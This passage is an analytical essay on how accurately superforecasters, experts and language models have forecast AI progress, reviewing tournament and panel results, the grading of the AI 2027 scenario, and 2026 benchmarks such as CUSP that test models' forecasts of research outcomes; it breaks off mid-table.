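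The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, while a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual, but it didn't beat the trend formula either.

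Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
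| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Low probabilities for things that happened are not always a mistake. If each figure is the chance given to progress at least as fast as what happened, a calibrated forecaster's figures would be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. The chance that all four would be 20.1% or lower is then about 1 in 600 if the questions are unrelated. If a single surprise settled all four, the chance is 1 in 5. The real chance must be somewhere between, so the superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI progress, but four questions can't show it conclusively. The Olympiad question is also slightly unfair to them, because the institute asked for the year of the first gold medal, and that question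 could resolve by 2025 only if AI progress was fast.

Of the two groups, the superforecasters had the better forecasting records but were less accurate on AI. They gave the actual AI outcomes less than half the probability that the experts did, even after months of exchanging arguments. A finer test would compare each person's score on AI with their score on other subjects, but four closely related AI items are too few for that.

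Some of the superforecasters' failure may be due to how far ahead they had to forecast, and not to the subject of AI. These forecasts covered up to three years, while the longest question in the original superforecasting tournament stayed open for 418 days. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* quotes Tetlock's finding that experts' accuracy in his earlier research "declined toward chance five years out". More recent forecasts over shorter periods help separate the two explanations.

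### What the expert panel expected, and what happened

The institute has surveyed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel since June 2025. The panel includes about 60 superforecasters and the writer Benjamin Todd. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd compares his own and other people's forecasts with 18 months of results.

| Question | Median forecasts | What had happened by autumn 2026 |
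|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score in 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score in 2026 | Experts 14% | At least 33% |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | About $105 billion by July 2026 |
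| AI solves or substantially helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2030 | Experts 20.4%, superforecasters 20.5% | Open, because the question requires recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute |

The clearest miss is on FrontierMath. Murphy and colleagues report that only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more for 2030, and AI passed that level in 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026 and 97% for 2030, so he was about right on how high the score would go but expected it years too late.

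The result on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems, is weak evidence about how badly the experts misjudged the models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. A note below the article says that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The four leading models before it had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval around 33% runs from about 12% to 62%, which includes the experts' forecast of 14%. That forecast was still wrong, because the question resolves on the published score. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15.

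The METR question covered a much shorter period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the longest task AI could complete with 80% reliability was one that takes a person 1.5 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. AI had nearly reached the level that experts and superforecasters forecast, with more than seven months to go. It is therefore hard to explain the underestimates by long time spans alone.

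Revenue also grew faster than forecast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion, three times its level a year earlier, and Anthropic's at a reported $65 billion by the end of July. Todd's own forecast, a median of $225 billion for leading AI companies at the end of the year, may have been too high.

How well the panel forecast AI use at work depends on the starting figure. Todd says that most people expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025 and that the outcome was 5.7%. But the institute had shown its panel a starting value of 2%, which came from an early version of a paper. The later version implies about 4.1%. The panel therefore expected AI-assisted work to double from its starting value, while the actual rise from 4.1% to 5.7% was only about 40%. If the figures are comparable, the forecast was too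 low mainly because the starting value was too low, and the panel may even have expected faster growth than occurred.

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, that AI experts did better, and that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. The 2022 tournament supports his ranking of superforecasters below experts, but the panel's later answers mostly don't. Superforecasters and experts gave almost the same answers on the Millennium Prize and METR questions. The median year superforecasters gave for AI completing eight-hour tasks with 80% reliability was 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

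Any review written before the questions close also has a selection effect. A record score never falls, so by October 2026 a forecast of the end-of-year record could already have proved too low, but not too high. The errors known by then would lean towards underestimates even if forecasters had no bias. This can't explain the FrontierMath forecasts, which AI overtook years early, but it does make a list of recent misses look more one-sided than a complete record would.

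Todd's score illustrates how little a few questions can show. Three of the five outcomes he formally forecast fell within his stated ranges, and his forecasts for the other two were too low. If his ranges ran from the 25th to the 75th percentile, as the panel's did, a calibrated forecaster would expect two or three of the five outcomes to fall inside.

### A solved problem and a prize are different outcomes

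In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems in mathematics. Todd says almost no one predicted this progress. Over 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd himself estimated a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and solving problems that need new ideas.

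The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered this round of the survey in August and September 2025. Under the forecasting institute's rules for the panel's question, a published solution counts only if mathematicians generally accept it and the Clay Mathematics Institute recognises it. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, and the two-year wait after publication alone rules out recognition before September 2028.

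The 2027 part of the question will therefore almost certainly resolve as no. If Todd's 7% was his answer to that part, he will get an excellent Brier score of about 0.005 for a forecast he calls "woefully off". Someone who foresaw the mathematics but ignored the rule and said 70% would score 0.49. The 2030 part is still uncertain because recognition can take much longer than two years, so the panel's 20% could still turn out to look reasonable.

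A tester who wants to know whether a forecaster understands AI should ask separately whether the problem will be solved and whether the Clay institute will give the award. Otherwise the forecaster's record will also reflect knowledge of the institute's procedures.

### Why forecasters expected too little

One explanation is that forecasters relied on base rates from a slower period. The superforecaster Dan Mayland reasoned that the Millennium problems were roughly 100 years old on average and that people had solved only one. He still gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median, because he put weight on a statement by Google DeepMind's chief executive that a solution might be a year and a half away. Todd says he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old one and the new one.

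The METR forecasts fit this explanation well. Since 2019, time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April 2026, that pace gives about 3.4 hours at the end of the year, the median expert's forecast. Doubling every four months gives about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. The match is only approximate because the seven-month figure comes from METR's horizons at 50% reliability. Still, the typical panelist seems to have answered as if the recent acceleration would not continue.

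A forecast also depends on the scale used to extrapolate scores. Todd did not fully appreciate that, on a steady logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. If it had kept rising at the same rate in percentage points for nine months, it would have reached about 67%. At the same rate in log-odds, it would have reached about 89%, much closer to the actual 94%. However, it is easy to pick the better scale afterwards, and log-odds would not have predicted the slowdown on SWE-bench Verified.

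A second explanation is that superforecasters have learned to expect little change, a habit that usually helps on short-term geopolitical questions. *Hurdles of using forecasting* gives the example of a catastrophe with a 2% chance of happening each year. Until it happens, someone who always says 0% will have a better record than someone who correctly says 2%, and there is an 82% chance that it won't happen in the first ten years. A tournament could easily reward people for ignoring rare breaks with the past.

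The climate questions in the 2022 tournament are evidence against the general explanation that forecasters assume nothing will change. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be. Assuming no change would have led to the opposite error. The forecasters seem instead to have expected moderate progress in both fields, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology.

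Lack of knowledge about AI does not seem to be the main reason superforecasters' probabilities were too low. It would explain why experts gave higher probabilities in 2022, but those were also too low, as were those of the AI researchers in the 2024 survey. Murphy and colleagues also found no systematic differences on their panel between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists. If knowledge of the technology were what mattered most, the computer scientists should have stood out.

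The choice of participants may matter as much as their expertise. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, was more optimistic about AI's effects than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament. A different group of forecasters with equally good general scores might therefore have predicted AI progress more or less accurately.

The last explanation is that forecasters were surprised once and commentators have counted that surprise many times. The same improvement in AI's reasoning probably raised the scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, lengthened METR's time horizons and helped to solve the open mathematics problems, so those four misses could be little more than one piece of evidence.

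But forecasters have underestimated AI progress in more than one period. An earlier analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in a Metaculus tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks, and that Metaculus's record on AI questions was better than chance but worse than its average. Forecasts in the 2022 tournament and the panel's forecasts since 2025 were also too low. If each of the three cases were independent and equally likely to be too low or too high, all three would be too low one time in eight. The periods overlap somewhat, and the AI Digest survey's medians for 2025 were mostly close to the actual results, so a lasting bias is plausible but not established.

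Of these explanations, reliance on an outdated pace has the best support, and forecasters can correct it once they recognise the new pace. Todd says his forecasts improved after he did so in late 2025. The panel's superforecasters moved in the same direction between mid-2025 and spring 2026, raising their expectations of AI's impact by 2040. The increase was 0.39 points on a ten-point scale of technological importance, about twice the experts' increase. The superforecasters' METR forecasts suggest that they may not have moved far enough.

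### Do AI forecasters have the same weakness?

In his November 2026 essay, Alexander calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", a subject on which methods that work elsewhere seem to fail. He writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI's advances every year, and that in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

Models and human forecasters are likely to make the same error, because models learn from what people have written, much of it from before progress sped up, and their search tools find forecasts by the same experts and markets. A model that relies heavily on a prediction market's price will also repeat the market's mistake. Averaging the forecasts of many models, or of models and people, would then do little to reduce the error.

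Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a special problem. A single success for AI is little evidence that a 5% forecast was unreasonable. And if the forecast question required a prize committee's approval, AI solving the problem may not make the forecast wrong. Their position is harder to defend for the FrontierMath and revenue forecasts, because AI and the companies passed the forecast figures well ahead of schedule. But those forecasts covered a single, unusually fast period.

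Alexander also reports a case in which general accuracy clearly failed to carry over to conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. The Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions and sometimes seemed to misunderstand the task. The people he spoke to expected steady improvement but thought AI was still behind top superforecasters. Many useful questions about AI are conditional, such as how a restriction on chip exports would affect the next generation of models. A system's score on ordinary questions should not be taken as its score on conditional ones.

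### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasters overestimated AI progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, so a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. In July 2026, with more data, they gave a preliminary estimate of about 75%.

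The errors varied a lot from question to question. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation passed $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annualised revenue of about $20 billion was slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. By September 2026, the scenario's revenue figure for the largest AI company was $38 billion, well below the roughly $65 billion Anthropic was earning.

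The overall grade also depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to score their own predictions. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the mean pace for 2025 to 75% and the median to 84%. METR's time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve Lifland and Kokotajlo originally published, which contained an error.

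*AI 2027* described the future its creators thought most likely, which may differ from their median forecast, so actual progress falling behind the scenario is a less serious miss than falling behind a median. The miss still shows that someone could expect too much from AI in the same year that most forecasters expected too little. Todd ranks the scenario among the most accurate forecasts, but he ranked it after the results were known, so part of its success may be luck.

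Naam objects instead to using benchmark trends to predict what AI can do at work. He estimates from an index of many benchmarks that leading models should have been able to complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability by 1 September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its internal work and 177 times Google's, which implies that the companies' estimates were about 12 and 9 minutes. The length of task that models could handle inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend predicted.

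Naam lists several replies to his argument. The index may be a poor guide to task length, Anthropic may be well ahead of the two companies with published data, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. The last could matter a great deal, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, even a perfect model could only just reach 80%. But measurement problems probably can't fully explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Benchmarks mostly contain tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while research often involves unclear goals and missing information.

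This is consistent with the finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores. Someone could underestimate METR's time horizon and still greatly overestimate what AI does at work by treating the two as the same. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by late 2026. Whether forecasters guess too high or too low therefore seems to depend on the type of question, and a forecaster's record on benchmarks may be a poor guide to their accuracy on adoption.

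A good record on AI capabilities may not extend to politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the years to 2026. Kokotajlo was right that chatbots would develop into agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training run in 2024. He was mostly wrong about propaganda, censorship and the internet splitting into ideological camps. *AI 2027* also described China bringing its AI companies under central control by mid-2026, which didn't happen. One person's predictions are a small sample, but they suggest that skill at extending technical trends doesn't transfer much to other kinds of forecasting.

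### Using a general rating on AI questions

A good general rating is still useful. The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament did far better overall than educated members of the public, and reading the rules carefully helps as much on AI questions as on others. There is little reason to trust a model's forecasts of AI progress if it forecasts badly on every other subject. But if two models both have strong records, the one that scores slightly better on elections and markets may well be worse at forecasting AI progress.

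A simple trend is the more informative comparison for a model's forecast. If the two differ, the user should look for the reason, such as evidence that progress has sped up or that a benchmark is close to its ceiling. In 2022, individual forecasters with excellent records failed to beat simple trend formulas, so users need evidence that a model can.

Raising every AI forecast to make up for past underestimates would be a mistake. Superforecasters gave the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament an average probability of 9.7%. An adjustment in log-odds that turns 9.7% into 50% would also turn Mayland's 2% for a Millennium Prize award by 2027 into 16%, even though the two-year rule had almost ruled out an award by then. It would also have made forecasts for SWE-bench Verified worse.

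For decisions that depend on AI progress, a model's record on the relevant type of AI question is a better guide than its general rating, which should serve as a substitute only when that record is missing. In that case, widening the forecast's range is safer than shifting it. A forecast of 3.4 hours for METR's time horizon would have been more useful with a range that reached 6 or 7 hours, since the forecaster could not know in April which of the two growth rates would hold.

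## What models have scored on AI-progress questions

In 2026, several groups tested language models on questions about AI research. Some asked whether or when a result would appear, some asked what an experiment would show, and one asked what researchers would publish next. Very few collected probabilities for events that had not happened yet, which a superforecaster-style rating needs.

### CUSP: questions made from published results

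The largest of these tests is the CUSP benchmark, described in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It covers 4,760 scientific results published between January 2024 and March 2026, including 1,141 in AI. The natural-science results come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Most of the AI results come from lists of popular papers, and 59 come from benchmark leaderboards.

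GPT-4o wrote four kinds of question from the results, and xAI's Grok-3 removed those that were vague or didn't match the source. The yes/no questions ask whether a method will achieve a result by a given date. The answer is always "yes" for the published results, so GPT-4o altered the claims to get questions with the answer "no". For example, one paper reported a film one micrometre thick that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and the altered question asked about 75 decibels. Multiple-choice questions ask which of four technical approaches will produce the result. Date questions ask for a month and year. Open questions ask the model to propose a method, which another model marks out of ten.

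The researchers tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama 3.3. All six were behind the leading models by late 2026.

On results published after each model's training cutoff, yes/no accuracy ranged from 45.3% for Llama 3.3 to 52.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-20B. Answering "no" every time would have scored 57%, because CUSP has 3,656 altered claims and 2,755 true ones. The models hardly distinguished true claims from altered ones. Across all the questions, including those from before its cutoff, GPT-5.4 answered "yes" to 63.5% of the true claims and 60.3% of the altered ones. Llama 3.3 answered "yes" to more than 90% of both. The other four answered "yes" slightly more often to the altered claims.

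### What the altered claims can show

A good forecaster could also score near 50% on such questions, even though these results look very poor. An expert might not know whether the best film would reach 70 decibels or 75. If she gave the first a 42% chance and the second 38%, she would answer "no" to both and get one right. GPT-4o's instructions suggested changes of about this size, such as raising a score from 94.2% to 95.8%.

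Some of the "no" answers may also be wrong. The checks confirmed that the source no longer supported the altered claim, but they didn't rule out that someone else had achieved the claimed result. Another AI company could easily have reached the higher score by the deadline, and a model that answered "yes" would then have lost the point despite being right.

On results from after their cutoffs, GPT-5.4 scored only 55%, DeepSeek R1 58% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 67%, even though they could search the web freely and find the published papers. These scores are the clearest sign of a problem. One altered question added the condition that catalyst particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. GPT-5.4 found the right paper and answered yes, although the abstract didn't mention that size. The yes/no questions therefore partly test careful reading.

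The models also stated how confident they were in each answer. GPT-5.4's average confidence was 70%, but it was right only half the time. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, ranged from 0.20 to 0.31 for the six models in the detailed results, although the range in the main text is 0.16 to 0.31.

The choice of questions probably accounts for some of this overconfidence. In one example, GPT-5.4 doubted that researchers would report a very specific finding about opioid drugs by December 2025, because such exact findings rarely appear by a given date. This reasoning is sensible, but CUSP contains only findings that did appear and altered versions of them. A forecaster who is well calibrated on ordinary questions could therefore look badly overconfident on CUSP.

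Wu and colleagues also report Brier scores for a sample of 500 results. The table covers forecasts made without web search about results published after each model's cutoff. The last column weights the true and altered claims equally.

| Model | True claims | Altered claims | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.242 | 0.296 | 0.269 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.146 | 0.442 | 0.294 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.391 | 0.213 | 0.302 |

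All three did worse than always forecasting 50%, which would score 0.25. When GPT-5.4 could search pages from before its cutoff, its score improved to 0.137 on the true claims but worsened to 0.450 on the altered ones. The search results seem to have made both kinds of claim look more likely.

### The results for AI alone

The table gives each model's scores on the AI-progress questions. Some of the questions cover outcomes from before the models' cutoffs, which the models could have seen in training.

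| Model | Yes/no accuracy | Multiple-choice accuracy | Date score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46.4% | 81.7% | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 76.5% | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45.7% | 52.0% | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o | 54.3% | 45.6% | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 54.8% | 36.6% | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7% | 33.2% | 0.55 |

The yes/no column mostly reflects how often each model answers "no". About 64% of the questions from AI sources have the answer "no", so always answering "no" would have beaten every model. If GPT-5.4 had answered "yes" at random, as often as it did across CUSP, it would have scored about 47%, and Llama 3.3 would have scored about 38% at its own rate. Both figures are very close to the models' actual scores.

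The models did better on questions about AI benchmarks, averaging 64%, the highest figure for any AI subfield. These seem to be the leaderboard questions, half of which use true claims and half altered ones, so always giving the same answer would score 50%. Luck probably helped, since this is the best result among many subfields. It is still the most encouraging yes/no result in CUSP for someone who wants forecasts of benchmark scores.

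On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the other four models. They seem to have a good sense of which methods are promising. That is useful to a researcher, but it isn't an estimate of how likely a method is to succeed by a given date.

### Why the dates came out late

The date score is 1 for the exact month, 0.90 for an error of one month and 0.30 for an error of a year. For results from after their cutoffs, all six models tended to give dates that were too late. The median error was 4 months for Llama 3.3, 6.5 months for GPT-5.4 and 26 months for GPT-4o.

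Some of this lateness comes from how the researchers selected the results, all of which had appeared by March 2026. Suppose 100 possible discoveries each have an even chance of arriving before or after January 2027. A forecaster who answers "January 2027" for all of them has no bias. But CUSP could include only the discoveries that arrived by March 2026, so her forecast would be too late for every one it included.

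This may also help explain why the models averaged 0.46 on AI dates and between 0.19 and 0.29 in the other fields. If they predict earlier dates for AI results than for results in biology or chemistry, their AI dates will be closer to a period that has already ended.

Wu and colleagues compare the models with a formula that always gives the average publication date. On questions from after GPT-5.4's cutoff, the formula scores 0.857 and GPT-5.4 scores 0.270. But the results in those questions all appeared between September 2025 and March 2026, which no forecaster could have known in advance. Llama 3.3 probably leads on dates through similar luck, because many of its answers fell around the middle of 2025, well inside the period that CUSP covers.

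Checking whether a model's answers to related questions agree can reveal errors without this problem. DeepSeek R1 gave a 70% chance that a model below a certain size would reach three benchmark scores by August 2025, but when asked for the date, it answered July 2026. Anyone who thinks an event is 70% likely by August 2025 should expect it by then, so at least one answer was wrong regardless of the outcome. The model GLM-4.5 reached the scores in August 2025.

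### The comparison with people

The researchers also compared GPT-4o with people on 100 AI results, giving both the same search results from before the cutoff. The people got 73% of the yes/no questions right, and GPT-4o got 52.5%. On multiple-choice questions, the people scored 67% and GPT-4o scored 40%. On date questions, the people scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54.

The yes/no gap is too large to be luck, but better forecasting may not be the cause. The researchers recruited people after many of the results had come out. They told people to skip any results they recognised, but someone could still remember roughly how good AI was at the time. For example, one altered question asks whether a system would reach 90% on a programming test called Aider Polyglot by June 2025. A programmer who remembered that the best scores were then around 85% could answer "no" without recognising the result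 itself.

GPT-4o also represents current models poorly. GPT-5.4 was 36 percentage points more accurate on the full set of AI multiple-choice questions, so the people might not outscore a newer model on questions of that type.

### The Time Capsule: forecasts made in advance

CUSP also includes a small test called the Time Capsule, with questions whose outcomes nobody knew when the models answered. One question was when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of using a computer, would reach 83%. The best score in April 2026 was 79.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any of the six models had predicted.

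This is only one outcome, however many models answered, and hardly any answer could have been too early. A forecast that extended the past trend would probably have been slightly late too. According to Epoch AI, the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, so scores had been rising by about two points a month. At that rate, the record would have reached 83% in early June.

The Time Capsule also has forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many subjects. When the models made their forecasts in April 2026, the best score with tools such as web search was 64.7%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The table compares this score with the forecasts for October.

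| Forecaster | Forecast for October 2026 | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | −0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75% | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 71% | −3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 69.5% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4o | 68% | −6.2 |
| No change since April | 64.7% | −9.5 |

The models missed by three points on average, and all of them beat the no-change forecast. The comparison is approximate because the score came out in November and the record at the end of October may have been different. Companies also give their models different tools, which can affect the scores.

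The models forecast an October score of between 59% and 68% on the version without tools. A straight-line trend from 21.6% in June 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026 gives about 78% for October, and a trend in log-odds gives about 77%. Claude Fable 5.2 didn't reach either figure even with tools, which usually raise scores, so both trends were probably too high. Here, the models may have been right to expect progress to slow.

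The models' longer-range forecasts already look too low. Four of the six forecast 72% or 73% with tools for April 2027, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed those figures about five months early. It also passed Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecast of 73% for October 2027. Human forecasters have often underestimated AI progress too.

Some of the forecasts also have a record score falling, which is impossible. GPT-OSS-20B forecast 75% for October 2026 and 73% for April 2027. Without tools, DeepSeek R1 forecast 64% for April 2027 and 62% for October 2027. GPT-OSS-20B's good result for October 2026 may therefore be largely due to chance.

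The Time Capsule's October forecasts for two other tests would be poor measures of skill, even with perfect outcome data, because the models' forecasts were so close together. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, they ranged from 95.2% to 96.5%, a difference of about three questions. On MMMLU, a general-knowledge test in many languages, they ranged from 93.3% to 94.2%.

All these forecasts are single numbers, so they can't be used to measure calibration. A tester who asked for quantiles could have checked whether the models' ranges were wide enough.

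### Predicting the result of an experiment

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* They started with working programs for eight past contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 proposed changes to the programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. The model that proposed a change also made it, and the researchers ran each changed program once.

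This produced 288 ideas, of which the researchers analysed 269 after excluding 19 with failed runs or missing predictions. Five models predicted the new score from the existing program, its score and the changed code. The outcomes came from new experiments, so the models could not have memorised them, though their training data may have included accounts of what worked in the original contests.

The researchers divided each change in score by the typical spread for that contest, plotted the predicted changes against the actual ones, and fitted a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in the predictions that the actual results explain. An R² of 1 would mean that all the points lie on the line.

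| Model | R² | Correct direction | Slope of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Only about 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a worse score would have been right roughly 57% of the time. All five models did clearly better than that, but even Claude Opus 5.5 made some large mistakes. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a change intended to worsen a program for recognising dog breeds. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted that the program's score would fall by 1.29 standard deviations, but it rose by 1.00.

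Accuracy also varied a lot between contests. Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts had an R² of 0.94 in the contest on detecting abusive comments and 0.39 in the one on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A rating based on one or two contests could have been very misleading.

Because all the slopes are below 1, Bansal and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate the size of changes. When a score rose by two standard deviations, Claude Opus 5.5 had typically predicted a rise of about 1.2. But a good forecaster with incomplete information would show the same pattern, because the largest changes partly result from things she could not foresee. If her predictions were right on average, the slope would equal R².

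Someone deciding which experiment to run needs the reverse relationship, which is how large the actual change tends to be for a given prediction. The slope of that line is R² divided by the slope in the table:

0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80

When Claude Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of one standard deviation, the actual improvement averages about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other four models, it averages between 0.62 and 0.72. By this measure, all five models predict changes that are too large. The study's main finding about size correctly describes the largest changes, but it does not show that users should scale the predictions up.

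The researchers also checked whether models were too optimistic about their own ideas and found no sign of it, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants models to forecast AI research they take part in. However, the experiments were small, with a limit of 15 minutes each, and the researchers ran each only once, so they do not know how much of the error was random. The study did not test Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which Anthropic and OpenAI have since released.

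### How much past results help

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied experiments closer to the work of AI companies. They collected 2,653 records from nine research settings, including training small language models, improving larger ones at mathematics or programming, and making a model run faster. Claude Opus 5 predicted how much each proposed change would improve the result.

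The main measure was rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the experiments in the right order and about 0 if its order is random. Across five settings, Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 without past results and 0.77 with results from earlier experiments in the same setting. In a separate test on five language-model training settings, results from other settings raised the average from 0.63 to 0.73.

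Wang and colleagues compared 13 models in one setting. When given past results, even the worst model had a correlation of 0.64, slightly above the best model's 0.62 without them. More reasoning made much less difference. Without past results, Claude Opus 5 improved only from 0.61 at the lowest reasoning level to 0.65 at the highest, but with them it reached 0.89 at the lowest level.

These figures support giving forecasting models a briefing of recent results, but the results have to be relevant. A simple statistical formula predicted that one change to a training method would help because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The program being changed already used a version of that method, and the change made it worse. Claude Opus 5 predicted the decline almost exactly, even without seeing past results.

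The predictions also helped to choose experiments. When the model picked three of 16 candidates, access to past results from the same setting reduced the average loss from missing the best one by 58%. The model gave a single estimate for each experiment, so the study measured how well it ranked them and how large its errors were, but not its calibration.

### Picking the better idea

Another way to test research judgment is to ask a model which of two ideas will do better on a benchmark. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. GPT-5 chose the better idea 61.1% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reached 77.1% after training on past comparisons.

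Before that training, the small model's accuracy was 30% according to the paper's summary and 20.13% according to its introduction. Guessing would score 50% on average, so many of the model's answers were probably unusable or depended on something other than the ideas. The improvement to 77.1% therefore overstates how much the model learned about research.

The comparison with GPT-5 is more informative, since 61.1% is a plausible score for an untrained forecaster. It suggests that a small model trained on one kind of question can beat a larger general one. But the test used published results, which either model could have seen in its original training. Mule and colleagues also tested their models on newer papers from other fields and on another group's questions, and report that the skill carried over. In all these tests, the model only had to pick a winner, not give a probability.

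*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task. A model reads papers on an AI topic published up to a certain date and proposes five ideas. Another model then checks whether papers from roughly the next four months match the ideas. The benchmark covers 52 topics and 12 starting dates, which gives 624 tests.

When the models worked from a summary of recent research, GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 75.6% of the tests, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had one in 94.9%. The researchers found that the Qwen2.5 models made broader predictions, which are easier to match. For example, a prediction that researchers will "make language models more reliable" would match something almost every month. The researchers could not tell how much this breadth contributed to Qwen2.5-7B's higher score.

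### Results, benchmark scores and adoption

These studies test several skills, and a model could be good at one and poor at the others. The table shows what the models had to provide.

| Task | Model's answer | Scored with probabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a research result will appear by a date | Yes or no, with a confidence level | Yes, but on true and altered claims chosen afterwards |
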